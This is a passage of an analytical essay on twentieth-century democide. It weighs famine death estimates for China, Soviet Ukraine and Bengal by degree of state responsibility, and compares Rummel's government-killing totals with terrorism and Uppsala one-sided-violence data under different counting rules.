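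The highest well-known estimate of the famine's death toll comes from the historian Frank Dikötter, whose *Mao's Great Famine* (2010) assumes a normal death rate of 10 per 1,000. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda disputes this rate in *Great Leap into Famine* (2011). He puts the rate just after the 1949 revolution at about 25 per 1,000 and thinks it very unlikely that the communists could have cut it to 10 in under a decade. Doing so would have saved more than 30 million lives before the famine began.

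Famine deaths can also be estimated from censuses, but the population shortfall includes people who were never born. The Cato Institute's *There's a mystery in China that's decades old* projects China's population growth up to 1958 forward and gets 711 million people for 1962. The actual population was 659 million, about 52 million lower. Subtracting the babies who would have been born in normal years but weren't leaves 36 million deaths. This subtraction is uncertain because babies whose birth and death were never registered look the same in a later census as babies who were never born. Some couples also only postponed having children, and births rebounded after the famine.

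These choices produce most of the spread in the published estimates for the Great Leap. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, and *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province* list the main ones:

| Deaths (millions) | Who | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5 | Ansley Coale, 1981 | Official Chinese death figures |
| 30 | Judith Banister, 1987 | Censuses, with corrections for unregistered deaths |
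| 32.5 | Cao Shuji, 2005 | Local histories known as gazetteers |
| 36 | Yang Jisheng, 2008 | Party archives and other public records |
| 38 | Chang and Halliday, 2005 | Yearly death rates, as above |
| 45 or more | Dikötter, 2010 | Cao's figure, raised to fit party archives |

Dikötter compared reports in provincial archives with the gazetteers, found that the gazetteers gave lower numbers, and added about 12 million deaths to Cao's total. Bianco (2011), in *Frank Dikötter, Mao's Great Famine*, finds the book careful with its sources but regrets that it has no demographic perspective. Ó Gráda is harsher, and notes that specialist demographers had estimated between 18 and 32.5 million deaths. Their range is better to use, because Dikötter's addition depends on local discrepancies and on a baseline that few demographers would accept. Rummel's estimate of 38 million is above the demographers'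 range.

Some neo-Maoist scholars in China put the toll at only two or three million, which a reviewer in the Dublin Review of Books calls ridiculously low. Even Lin Yunhui, a retired historian at China's National Defense University, gives about 30 million in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Advancing a milder version of Mao's calamities*. Monthly Review's *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward* makes a more reasonable objection, that the official figures came out two decades later, during a campaign against Mao's legacy, and outsiders could not check how officials had gathered them. That is a good reason for a wide range, but it gives little support to a toll of two or three million, which would require lost births to account for nearly all of the 52 million missing people.

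Markevich and colleagues report totals from 5 to 10.8 million deaths for the Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933. Robert Conquest, who wrote before the archives opened, gave 7 million. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, who combined economic statistics with archival documents, give 5.5 to 6.5 million, and a group of Russian historical demographers gives 7.2 to 10.8 million. Michael Ellman's figure of about 8.5 million is not comparable, because it includes victims of repression from 1930 to 1933. Kazakhstan lost 1 to 1.5 million people and Ukraine 2.6 to 3.9 million. Rummel gives 5 million for Ukraine, a little under half of the deaths he assigns to the collectivisation years in *Lethal Politics*. That is above the demographers' range for Ukraine, even if every famine death there was intentional.

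### Four degrees of responsibility

Rummel, in *Democide in Totalitarian States*, warned against calling a famine genocide when it results from bad agricultural policy. A single line between murder and bad policy leaves many famines unplaced, though. Marcus (2003), in *Famine Crimes in International Law*, uses four degrees, from governments that starve a population on purpose to governments that are too incompetent or corrupt to respond to a drought. Marcus puts officials who have learned that their policy is lethal in the same degree as officials who ignore the evidence. Rummel's reversal depended on that difference, so the scale below separates them:

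1. Starvation as a weapon: officials want people to starve, or to submit because they are starving.
2. Knowing continuation: officials know that a policy is killing people and keep to it for the sake of something else.
3. Recklessness: officials ignore warnings, or have made it dangerous for anyone to warn them.
4. Plain failure: officials would like to prevent the famine but lack the means or the competence.

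In some cases, starvation is clearly a weapon. During the Ethiopian famine of 1983 to 1985, which struck rebellious regions hardest, the foreign minister told an American diplomat that food was "a major element in our strategy against the secessionists". In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary force at war with the army, besieged the city of El Fasher for about eighteen months, kept food out, and captured it in October 2025. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, through which UN agencies and aid groups monitor hunger, found famine there. The force is not a recognised government, but it rules much of Darfur, so under Rummel's rules it would be a quasi-state and its victims would count as democide.

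Conquest, in *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986), and Anne Applebaum, in *Red Famine* (2017), argue that Stalin deliberately used famine against Ukraine. Davies and Wheatcroft disagree. They found that the Soviet harvest fell in 1932, and they argue that Ukraine suffered most because it was a major farming region with bad weather. Nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukrainians. Ellman argues that Stalin did not plan the famine but, once it had begun, let people he regarded as idlers and enemies starve, although he could have saved many of them by stopping grain exports or importing food.

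The sequence of decisions fits Ellman's view fairly well. In July 1932 Stalin's deputies Molotov and Kaganovich forced reluctant Ukrainian party leaders to accept the full grain quota. Liber (2016), in *Total Wars and the Making of Modern Ukraine, 1914–1954*, argues that Stalin's circle already understood that famine would follow. Stalin lowered the targets later that year, but in December the leadership ordered officials to crush "counter-revolutionaries" who resisted collection, and in January 1933 it closed Ukraine's borders to stop peasants from leaving in search of food. Officials also took other foods from villages that missed their grain quotas. Food aid to Ukraine in 1932 came to about 15 grams per person per day.

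Markevich and colleagues tested whether the harvest or anti-Ukrainian policy better explains who died, starting with the food supply. Ukraine harvested 9.1 million tons of grain in 1932, and the state took 4.2 million. That left rural people half a kilogram each per day, when they needed 0.78. If the state had taken nothing from them, they would have had 1.01 kilograms. The other republics had enough grain without Ukraine's.

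They then compared 19 provinces in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus between 1923 and 1940. No records give deaths by ethnic group, so they tested whether provinces with a larger share of Ukrainians had higher death rates than provinces with similar grain production. In 1933, the estimated death rate was higher by 51 per 1,000 in a province made up entirely of Ukrainians than in one with none. Grain production did not predict deaths. The pattern also held outside Ukraine, but not for other minorities or in the famine of 1892 under the tsars, so a lasting feature of Ukrainian farming or village life is an unlikely explanation. The state also took a larger share of the harvest where more Ukrainians lived, with a difference of 18 percentage points between an entirely Ukrainian province and one with no Ukrainians.

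To measure the effect, they recalculated the deaths as if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else. This lowered excess deaths in the three republics by 77 percent, from 2.26 million to 0.51 million, and in Ukraine alone by 92 percent. About half of the effect came from the unequal seizure of grain. These percentages cover only registered deaths, which are well below the demographers' totals, and leave out Kazakhstan, which lacks reliable records. They measure how unequal the policy's effects were and cannot show what Stalin wanted. But they seriously weaken the view that Ukraine suffered merely because it grew grain. Given these results and the closed borders, the famine in Ukraine was at least a case of knowing continuation, and by early 1933 it was probably a case of starvation as a weapon.

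China's Great Leap famine, by contrast, followed few ethnic lines and killed many people in the rural areas that had been the leaders' political base. Meng and colleagues calculated that even after the state had taken its share, the countryside still had almost three times the food needed to prevent mass death, but the food was in the wrong places. They found that death rates were higher in provinces that grew more food per person. Because officials had inflated the harvest figures, the researchers estimated production from weather and land quality. They also checked the result at county level, using the number of people born around the famine who were still alive in 1990.

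They attribute this to how the state collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from fertile regions. Suppose the state expects 300 kilograms of grain per person in a fertile province and 220 in a poor one, and plans to take everything above 200, which is 100 from the first and 20 from the second. If both harvests fall 30 percent short and the collectors still take the planned amounts, the fertile province keeps 110 kilograms per person, less than the 134 left in the poor one, even though it grew more.

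Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. Ó Gráda found that the famine was worst in the poorest regions and where harvests fell furthest. The link to harvests is consistent with Meng and colleagues' account, since a bigger shortfall means more over-collection. The link to poverty is harder to reconcile with it, although a province can grow a lot of grain per person and still be poor.

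Such a system can kill millions without anyone intending it, if a quota stays fixed when the harvest fails and people are afraid to report the failure. According to The New Republic's *The Monster*, party leaders purged 3.6 million officials during the Leap, and frightened local officials invented harvest figures that the central government then used to decide how much grain to take. Rummel emphasised the danger that an unchecked elite will kill as it pleases. Concentrated power created a different danger here, because officials who feared punishment withheld information the leaders needed.

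How much that excuses Mao depends on the date. In early 1959 he was worried enough to declare himself a conservative, and the leadership planned to use a meeting in Lushan that summer to slow the Leap. Then the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap, Mao turned against him, and the campaign resumed. Dikötter believes that a change of course at Lushan would have limited the deaths to millions instead of tens of millions. Death rates peaked the following spring, so most of the victims died after Mao had punished a senior minister for warning him.

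Historians disagree about what the leaders knew after that. The journalist Jasper Becker, reviewing Dikötter's book, says the archives show that they were well informed throughout. Ó Gráda thinks the book's own narrative is consistent with Beijing realising slowly, and even the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, seems to have grasped the extent of the disaster only when he visited his home village in 1961. Both could be right if reports arrived and the leaders refused to believe them. The leaders were at least reckless after Lushan, and Rummel's definition includes recklessness, so he could have counted most of the famine deaths without deciding whether Mao knew everything. Dikötter estimates that at least 2.5 million of the victims died by torture, beating or summary killing, which is murder under any definition, though Ó Gráda considers that number a weakly supported guess.

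The Bengal famine of 1943 took place under British rule. The official inquiry put the deaths at about 1.5 million, and the economist Amartya Sen later argued for about 3 million. Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off rice imports. The authorities removed rice and boats from coastal districts to keep them from invading Japanese troops, and they prioritized feeding Calcutta. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen showed that food prices rose far beyond what rural labourers could afford on their wages, so they starved while others could still buy food. The provincial government never formally declared a famine, which would have obliged it to provide relief, and the War Cabinet in London turned down most requests for ships to bring grain.

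The first months of the Bengal famine look like failure made worse by wartime policy. By the summer of 1943, British ministers knew that people were starving and chose to use the ships for the war. That is knowing continuation, although historians dispute how many ships they could have spared. Withholding aid in a famine is democide under Rummel's rules, but his total of 816,000 for Britain is too small to include the Bengal deaths. Counting them would raise the democracies' toll from 2 million to between 3.5 and 5 million.

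### Whether democracies prevent famine

Sen's best-known claim about famine, which also starts from Bengal, is that no sizable famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press. Sen considers famines easy to prevent because they usually threaten a small part of the population, which a government can protect with paid public work or cheap food. Governments that must win elections have a reason to act in time, and they can learn from newspapers where people are going hungry. India had famines until the end of British rule and has had none on that scale since. China had no free press or opposition, and its government kept the policies of the Leap for about three years. Sen often cites Mao's 1962 speech to the 7,000 officials, in which Mao admitted that without democracy leaders do not learn what is happening below them.

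If Sen is right, democracy makes each of the four degrees less likely. Voters can punish politicians for deliberate starvation, and warnings are hard to suppress. A dictatorship might get those warnings from another source, perhaps AI, but its leaders would still not fear losing an election.

Critics point out that most democracies have been too rich to have famines, so the claim that democracy prevents famine has had few real tests. The political scientist Olivier Rubin examined food crises in poor democracies, including those in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, and found that elections and newspapers had not reliably produced a quick response. Defenders can reply that these crises killed far fewer people than the great famines, or that these democracies barely functioned. The second reply risks making the claim true by definition, if any democracy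 that has a famine is counted as dysfunctional.

Democracy also does much less about ordinary hunger than about famine. Marcus notes that India still has one of the world's largest malnourished populations. In 1989, Sen and the economist Jean Drèze pointed out that India's normal death rate was so much higher than China's that about every eight years India had as many additional deaths as China had in its famine. This kind of hunger produces no sudden crisis for newspapers to report, and every count of democide leaves it out because no single event raises the death rate above normal.

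Sen's wording also excludes colonies. Britain had elections and newspapers in 1943, but Bengalis could not vote out the War Cabinet. German civilians also could not vote out the British government that blockaded them during the First World War. The evidence for Sen's claim, like the evidence for Rummel's ranking of governments, is good only where the victims are citizens and voters.

### Democide totals under different famine rules

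Rummel's 1994 total of 169 million deaths includes 5 million from the famine in Ukraine. The table starts from the remaining 164 million and adds famines one degree at a time. It uses the estimates above, with Rummel's 5 million as the highest value for Ukraine. It keeps Rummel's other figures, which include some deaths from hunger in camps and from smaller famines. The last row uses Meng and colleagues' estimate that about 70 million people died in famines during the twentieth century.

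Moving Ukraine's famine to another row would change the totals by at most 5 million. Moving the Great Leap famine would change them much more. Whether its deaths count as killing by the state depends on whether Mao knew about the famine, or on whether a leader who punishes people for bringing bad news is responsible for what he then fails to learn.

| Famine deaths that count | What the rule adds (millions) | Democide total (millions) |
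|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 164 |
| Starvation as a weapon | Ukraine, 2.6 to 5 | 167 to 169 |
| Also knowing continuation, if Mao did not know | Bengal, 1.5 to 3 | 168 to 172 |
| Also knowing continuation, if Mao knew, or recklessness in either case | The Great Leap, 18 to 45 | 186 to 217 |
| Every famine death, including plain failure | All famines, about 70 altogether | Roughly 230 |

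## Deaths caused by terrorists, rebels and other non-state groups

The figure of 518,000 deaths that people compare with Rummel's 169 million comes from one row of a table, with a short footnote. Specialists in terrorism keep much more detailed records, but these begin only in 1970 and leave out some of the largest massacres by armed groups. Nobody has counted killings by non-state groups over the whole century in nearly as much detail as Rummel counted killings by governments.

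### What counts as terrorism

The best-known record is the Global Terrorism Database, a list of more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains it from news reports and other public sources. In START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), terrorism means illegal violence, or the threat of it, by someone other than a state who seeks a political, economic, religious or social goal by frightening or coercing people. The attack must be deliberate, and it must also pass at least two of three further tests:

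- The attackers have a political, economic, religious or social aim.
- They want to intimidate, coerce or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims.
- The attack goes beyond what the laws of war allow, for instance because it targets civilians.

An attack needs to meet only two of the tests to be included in the database, so a rebel ambush on an army patrol can be included if the rebels have a political aim and want to intimidate the public. START's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the database contains some insurgent attacks but should not be treated as a full list of them.

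The definition excludes terror that a government carries out itself. It also excludes most deaths in battles between rebels and armies, and killings purely for profit, such as most of those by drug cartels. Riots seldom qualify, because few of them have planners who want to send a message to a wider public. The data start in 1970, so they leave out the Algerian war of independence. They also leave out 1993, because the index cards for that year disappeared before the security firm that collected the early records passed them to START. The series ends with partial data for 2021, because START lost its funding.

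### The toll and where it falls

The database records more than 310,000 deaths from 1970 to 2014, according to the data company Knoema, and about 170,000 of them occurred in 2000 or later. That leaves roughly 140,000 from 1970 to 1999.

Deaths peaked at more than 44,000 in 2014 and then fell every year. START's *Global Terrorism in 2017* (2018) gives more than 26,400 for 2017, Maryland Today reports nearly 23,000 for 2018, and START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020) gives more than 20,300 for 2019. The tolls for 2015 and 2016 must therefore each lie between 26,400 and about 44,000. Adding these years to the earlier total gives somewhere between 430,000 and 470,000 deaths for 1970 to 2019.

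These figures include the attackers, as Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths* explains. Attackers made up more than a quarter of the dead in 2019. Some of the growth over time also comes from better searching. In 2012 START began using software to sift more than a million news articles a day, and it warns that this change explains part of that year's steep rise in recorded attacks.

A small share of attacks causes many of the deaths. Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues (2014), in *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks*, found that attacks with 21 or more deaths made up only 3.5 percent of the attacks in the database but half of the deaths. The security news site HSToday reports that START found 176 days between 1970 and 2014 on which terrorists killed more than 100 people in one country, not counting the attackers. The first was in 1978, when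 arsonists killed more than 400 people in a cinema in Abadan, Iran. There were about four such days a year until 2013, and 26 in 2014.

For more recent years, the main source is the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, which uses a different database, TerrorismTracker, run by the risk consultancy Dragonfly. The index records 5,582 deaths in 2,944 attacks in 2025, which is 28 percent fewer deaths than in 2024 and the fewest since the series began in 2007.

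The Index's highest annual toll is 10,882, for 2015, while START's is about four times as high. Excluding attackers' deaths would close only a small part of that gap. The most likely explanation is that the two databases treat fighting inside wars such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan differently. A total for terrorism deaths is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which database it comes from.

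In 2025, 99 percent of deaths from terrorism were in countries affected by conflict, and just under 70 percent were in Pakistan, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Western countries had 57 deaths, nearly four times as many as in 2024.

Many victims of terrorism are soldiers. The deadliest attack of 2025 killed 120 soldiers at a military position in Burkina Faso, and ten of the year's twenty deadliest attacks struck troops or military positions. Across Burkina Faso, 643 of the 846 dead were police or soldiers. Leaving out battle deaths, as Rummel did when he counted killings by governments, would therefore lower the toll of terrorism, by more than half in some countries.

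The jihadist groups behind most of these attacks are also gaining territory. The Institute for Economics & Peace thinks the groups in sub-Saharan Africa are attacking fewer civilians because they want support in areas they recently captured. Civilian deaths in Burkina Faso fell from 996 in 2024 to 157 in 2025. If the Institute is right, part of the worldwide fall in terrorism happened because some groups have grown stronger and are starting to govern.

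### 11 September 2001 and the next-largest attacks

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,977 people, not counting the 19 hijackers, more than any other attack by a terrorist group. According to the risk website Likelier, terrorism has killed about 3,500 people in the United States since 1970, so these attacks account for roughly 85 percent of the deaths.

Even for the September 11 attacks, the recorded death toll depends on how the attacks are counted. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) uses a toll of 2,763, which covers only the World Trade Center. START enters attacks in different places separately, even if they are nearly simultaneous, so it has four entries for that day and splits the World Trade Center's dead between two of them, with about 1,400 each.

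That is probably why Wilson (2023), who used the same database, named a different event as the most damaging terrorist attack of 1970 to 2019. It was the Islamic State's murder of at least 1,570 captured Iraqi cadets and soldiers from Camp Speicher, near Tikrit, in June 2014. Wilson measured damage in years of life lost, and found that terrorism caused the loss of 19 million years over the whole period, less than 5 percent of the loss from natural disasters.

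The second-largest attack in Clauset and Woodard's data, which end in 2007, is the massacre of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda on 13 April 1994, during a genocide that the country's government organised. The killers at Camp Speicher belonged to an organisation that had just captured several Iraqi cities. Of the groups behind these three massacres, only al-Qaeda, which carried out the 11 September attacks, was a clandestine network, and even it had a sanctuary in Afghanistan under the Taliban.

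### Rummel's figure for non-state groups

Rummel's "Others" row covers 1900 to 1987. About 464,000 of the victims were people in the killers' own country and 54,000 were foreigners, so domestic guerrillas probably killed many more of them than international terrorists did. The total is several times START's figure for the late twentieth century, partly because it covers many more years and partly because Rummel included massacres by rebels and resistance fighters that START might treat as insurgency.

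The row omits some non-state groups because the table classifies some quasi-states and groups as democratic, authoritarian or totalitarian. It cannot include the pre-1949 Chinese communists, because their 3,466,000 victims are almost seven times the row's total.

Table 16A.1 of *Statistics of Democide* makes a cleaner division, into states, quasi-states and groups. Of its 218 entries, 77 are quasi-states or groups.

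Rummel's other tables put an upper limit on the number of people killed by groups without territory. He placed all such groups among his "lesser murderers", 156 states, quasi-states and groups that generally killed fewer than 100,000 people each. Together these 156 killed between 2.35 and 2.8 million people, depending on which of his books one uses. More than half of the 156 were governments. By Rummel's count, then, groups without territory killed more than half a million people and probably well under 2 million.

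In *The Crowd Of Lesser Murderers*, Rummel required a group to have leadership and organisation. The Nicaraguan Contras, Fidel Castro's rebels in Cuba and the French Resistance qualified, but rioters did not, nor did neighbours who attacked one another because of religion.

He thought he had found nearly all the governments and groups that murdered people in the high tens of thousands, but had missed many that killed hundreds or a few thousand. These gaps probably affect the figures for groups more than those for states, since groups tend to kill fewer people. His figures also stop before al-Qaeda's attacks and before most of the massacres by African rebel armies in the 1990s. The true non-state toll for the whole century must therefore be higher than 518,000, but these omissions are too small to bring it near the toll of governments.

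### Killers who were partly states

The Chinese communists are the largest borderline case. Calling them a quasi-state is reasonable for most of the period, since they taxed peasants, ran courts and raised armies. But Rummel's count for them starts in 1923, when the party had only a few hundred members. The case therefore belongs in any estimate of how much harm a small band of revolutionaries can do, and a rule that reclassifies groups once they gain territory would exclude it.

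The Chinese communists also allow a rough comparison of one movement before and after it took over a country. By Rummel's estimates, they killed about 130,000 people a year up to 1949 and about 900,000 a year from then until 1987. Much of the increase came from ruling far more people, but the share of the population they killed each year also rose, from 0.05 to 0.12 percent. Rummel's figures for China are too uncertain to conclude much from the rise in that share, but the sevenfold rise in yearly deaths shows how much control of a state can matter when the party and its ideology stay the same.

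China's warlords more clearly belong with the governments in a comparison between governments and terrorists. They were generals who governed whole provinces between the fall of the empire and the communist victory. Other states did not recognise their governments, but they had armies, collected taxes and ran prisons. Rummel attributes 910,000 deaths to them.

Rummel also classed Renamo, the Mozambican guerrilla movement, as a quasi-state, while START lists its attacks as terrorism. Rhodesia's intelligence service helped create Renamo, and South Africa later armed it. Rummel counted killings by gangs that a government arms as government killings, so one could attribute some of Renamo's victims to its sponsors.

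Terrorism researchers tend to draw that line elsewhere. If a state pays, arms or trains a group without directing it, they usually still count the group as non-state. They classify an attack as state terror only when government agents carry it out or direct it, and outsiders may not learn of the government's role for years. The bomb that destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988 killed 270 people and looked like the work of a terrorist group. More than a decade later, a court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer of the murders.

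Uppsala University's *UCDP: Sharp increase in conflicts and wars* (2025) reports that conflicts in which states actively support armed groups abroad became more common over the previous decade. The record of non-state killing therefore includes groups that owed much of their strength to a state, and may overstate what they could have done alone.

Rwanda's militias were even closer to the government. The most notorious, the Interahamwe, grew out of the ruling party's youth wing, and the army helped to train and arm it. In about a hundred days in 1994, soldiers, militiamen and civilians under the direction of local officials killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. Rummel's data end before 1994, but these killings clearly fit his definition of democide. When START lists one of these massacres as a terrorist attack, it counts the killers as a non-state group even though they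 were carrying out a government's policy.

The Islamic State changed category twice within about five years. It began as an insurgent network in Iraq. After it captured Mosul in June 2014, it ruled millions of people, collected taxes and ran courts, which would make it a quasi-state under Rummel's test. By early 2019 it had lost its last territory in Syria and Iraq and become a network again. START counted it as a terrorist organisation throughout. START's count of annual deaths peaked in 2014, when the Islamic State was conquering and governing cities, so some of the worst violence in the terrorism data came from an organisation acting much like a state.

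The largest omission from Rummel's non-state figure may be the killing that accompanied the partition of British India in 1947. Estimates of the death toll range from 200,000 to 2 million. Some of this was spontaneous communal violence, which Rummel excluded. But in Punjab many of the attackers belonged to organised bands, some led by former soldiers, and the forces of several princely states took part. Bands with leaders would meet Rummel's test for a non-state group.

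Even if such bands committed only half the murders, a toll of a million for Partition would add about 500,000 deaths to the 518,000, roughly doubling it. The killers had little more than rifles, swords and spears. They could kill on this scale because there were so many of them and because the departing British and the two new governments failed to stop them. This suggests that other non-state groups killed fewer people partly because most of them had far fewer participants and faced a government able to fight back, and not only because they lacked advanced weapons.

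### One rule for governments and groups

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, at Uppsala University in Sweden, avoids some of these problems by applying the same rule to governments and non-state groups. Since 1989 it has recorded one-sided violence, which means the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or organised group responsible for at least 25 such deaths in a calendar year. It counts deaths in fighting separately. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) describes two other categories, one for conflicts in which at least one side is a government, such as the war in Ukraine, and one for clashes between groups, such as Mexican cartels.

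The borderline cases show how much the choice of rule matters:

| Killers | Rummel's definitions | Global Terrorism Database | Uppsala data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamo | Quasi-state | Terrorist group | Non-state group |
| Rwandan militias in 1994 | Agents of the government | Terrorists, in at least one massacre | Mostly the government |
| Islamic State, 2014 to 2017 | Quasi-state | Terrorist group | Non-state group |
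| Rapid Support Forces in Sudan, 2025 | Quasi-state | Data had ended | Non-state group |

Whether governments or non-state groups killed more civilians depends largely on whether the Rwandan genocide is counted. Kristine Eck and Lisa Hultman introduced the Uppsala data, covering 1989 to 2004, in *One-Sided Violence Against Civilians in War* (2007). They found that rebels were more violent on the whole, while governments killed relatively few civilians except in a few years of mass killing. Governments have by far the larger toll for the period when Rwanda is included, but without it, rebels and other non-state groups were the main killers in a typical year.

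The Rwandan genocide has so much influence as a single case because it was so large. In 2024, governments and non-state groups worldwide killed fewer than 15,300 people in one-sided violence. At that rate, killing half a million people would take more than thirty years.

Recent years fit the pattern for typical years. *Organized violence 1989–2024* (Sollenberg, Öberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rise in one-sided killing in 2024 mainly to the Islamic State in Africa and to armed groups in Haiti. In 2025 the toll from one-sided killing jumped to about 76,500, the highest since 1994 (Uppsala University, *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states*, 2026). The main cause was the massacre in El Fasher after the Rapid Support Forces and their allies took the city. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) also names El Fasher among the main reasons 2025 was one of the most violent years since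 the Cold War.

Governments killed civilians in 2025 too. In an interview reproduced by Stealth Edit Watch, Therese Pettersson, who leads the Uppsala project, cited massacres in coastal and southern Syria and the killing of protesters by the Tanzanian authorities after an election.

The Global Terrorism Index gives Sudan a score of zero for 2025, so it seems not to count any of the killing in El Fasher. Haiti also scores zero. That year's totals of 5,582 deaths from terrorism and 76,500 from one-sided violence measure very different things, and the terrorism total leaves out the worst massacre by a non-state group in decades. Any argument from terrorism data that non-state groups are relatively harmless therefore omits the most dangerous of them.

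El Fasher is weak evidence for what a small group can do. The Rapid Support Forces grew out of militias that Sudan's own government had armed for its war in Darfur, and they later became an official force. By 2025 they had tens of thousands of fighters and held territory. The clandestine networks in the terrorism data are a closer match for a handful of people with a laboratory, while El Fasher is better evidence about would-be governments.

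The Uppsala data differ greatly from Rummel's estimates, which attribute almost all the killing between 1900 and 1987 to governments. The difference partly reflects a real change, since no government since 1989 has murdered people on the scale of Stalin's, Hitler's or Mao's, while armed groups in weak states have continued to kill civilians.

Another part of the difference comes from Uppsala's counting rules. Uppsala leaves out people whom a government kills in custody, and it does not count deaths from hunger or overwork as one-sided violence. These rules would exclude nearly all the 39.5 million deaths that Rummel attributes to Soviet camps, as well as the deaths of prisoners in North Korea today. Uppsala usually counts civilians killed when an army bombs a city as battle deaths, whereas Rummel counted indiscriminate bombing as democide. The same rules apply to governments and non-state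 groups, but they leave out methods that governments use far more often, because few groups have prison systems or air forces.

The Uppsala data are therefore good evidence that in an ordinary year non-state groups often kill more civilians by direct violence than governments do, but much weaker evidence that governments have become less dangerous overall. Even under Uppsala's narrower rule, a government committed the worst killing since 1989. Rwanda's government killed at least half a million people, while the Rapid Support Forces killed tens of thousands in El Fasher and al-Qaeda killed about 3,000 on 11 September. Of the three, Rwanda's government could command the most people and al-Qaeda the fewest, which supports the view that capacity explains much of the gap between states and terrorists.

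## How the gap changes with the counting rules and with a few extreme events

By Rummel's figures, governments killed about 326 times as many people as non-state groups did between 1900 and 1987. Two plausible changes to the calculation reduce the ratio to about seven to one.

### Four ratios from one table

Rummel counts 169,198,000 deaths in total and lists 518,000 of them under "Others". He attributes the remaining 168,680,000, about 326 times as many, to what he classifies as governments.

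The Soviet Union, communist China, Nazi Germany and Nationalist China account for 128,168,000 of the deaths. Other governments killed 40,512,000 people, 78 times as many as non-state groups killed.

The other change reclassifies some government killings as non-state and leaves the total the same. The Chinese communists killed 3,466,000 people before 1949 and the warlords killed 910,000, and neither ran a recognised state. Counting both as non-state groups raises the non-state toll to 4,894,000 and lowers the government toll to 164,304,000, which is about 34 times as many.

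| Counting rule | Killed by governments (millions) | Killed by non-state groups (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rummel's own classification | 168.7 | 0.5 | 326 |
| Without the four deadliest regimes | 40.5 | 0.5 | 78 |
| Chinese communists before 1949 and warlords as non-state | 164.3 | 4.9 | 34 |
| Both changes | 36.1 | 4.9 | 7 |

Reclassifying the two Chinese cases moves only 2.6 percent of the dead but cuts the ratio almost tenfold, while leaving out the four worst regimes removes three-quarters of the dead and cuts it only about fourfold. The non-state total is so small that moving a few million deaths into or out of it changes the ratio greatly, so the ratio depends more on who counts as a non-state group than on how many people Stalin or Mao killed. Correcting the Soviet camp deaths from the archives lowers the ratio only from 326 to about 260, and counting the Great Leap famine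 raises it only to between 360 and 420.

The 518,000 figure omits communal killing and many small massacres, and these omissions therefore matter a good deal. Rummel charted low and high estimates for democratic, authoritarian and totalitarian regimes, but none for "Others". Adding half a million deaths caused by organised bands during Partition would halve the ratio to about 166. Renamo and the White armies of the Russian civil war were also quasi-states. A consistent rule would move them to the non-state side along with the warlords, which would probably lower the ratios of 34 and 7 further.

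The gap can narrow only so far if "non-state" means a group without territory. Rummel's tables imply that such groups killed fewer than 2 million people. Even his low estimate for states, about 72 million, is 36 times that upper bound.

Leaving out the four deadliest regimes tests how much the ratio depends on them. It would be a mistake to treat 78 as a corrected figure, because it omits people who were killed. The test also removes the largest killers only from the government column, and the largest non-state killers should be left out too. Removing the pre-1949 communists from the enlarged non-state column leaves 1.4 million deaths, against 36.1 million for governments, and the ratio rises back to 25.

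The figure of 34 is the relevant one for armed movements that escape the control of a recognised government, while 326 is a closer fit for a sect or a terrorist cell.

### The ratio since 1989

Rummel's data end in 1987, and the Uppsala data on one-sided violence support only a rough ratio for 1989 to 2025. Rwanda's government and its militias killed at least 500,000 people in 1994. One-sided violence killed about 76,500 people worldwide in 2025 and just over 15,000 in 2024. If it killed 15,000 people in each of the 35 years other than 1994 and 2025, which is a guess, the total for the period outside the Rwandan genocide would be about 600,000.

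If non-state groups committed half of those killings, governments killed 800,000 people and groups killed 300,000, a ratio of a little under three to one. If groups committed all of them, they killed slightly more people than governments did. The ratio since 1989 is therefore probably between one to one and three to one.

Some of the fall from 326 is due to Uppsala's narrower counting rules, and much of the rest is because there has been no one like Stalin, Hitler or Mao since 1989.

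### Frequency, severity and the missing denominator

A ratio of totals does not measure how often a government or group kills on a large scale, or how many people it kills when it does.

Of the 432 state regimes in Rummel's data, 141 committed some democide. Of these, 36 killed hundreds of thousands of people, ten killed between one and ten million, and four killed more than ten million. So 50 regimes, about one in nine of all 432, killed at least 100,000 people. About one in 31 killed at least a million, and fewer than one in a hundred killed more than ten million.

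Rummel thought this distribution looked unnatural because only four regimes killed fewer than a thousand people, the same number that killed more than ten million. He believed he had missed mostly small killings. If so, the figure of one in three for "some democide" is too low, and the figure of one in nine for mass killing is more reliable.

The governments' toll averages about 380,000 deaths per regime across all 432 regimes, but that figure doesn't describe any real government well. The median is zero, because Rummel found no democide by 291 of the regimes.

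Ranking regimes by the share of the population they killed each year changes the order again. The Khmer Rouge killed about 8 percent of Cambodia's population each year, the Soviet Union 0.42 percent of its own and communist China 0.12 percent. The Soviet Union is eighth on Rummel's list of the fifteen most lethal regimes by this measure, and communist China isn't on it. The rate is more relevant to someone choosing a country to live in, but the total matters more for judging what the worst governments can do to the world.

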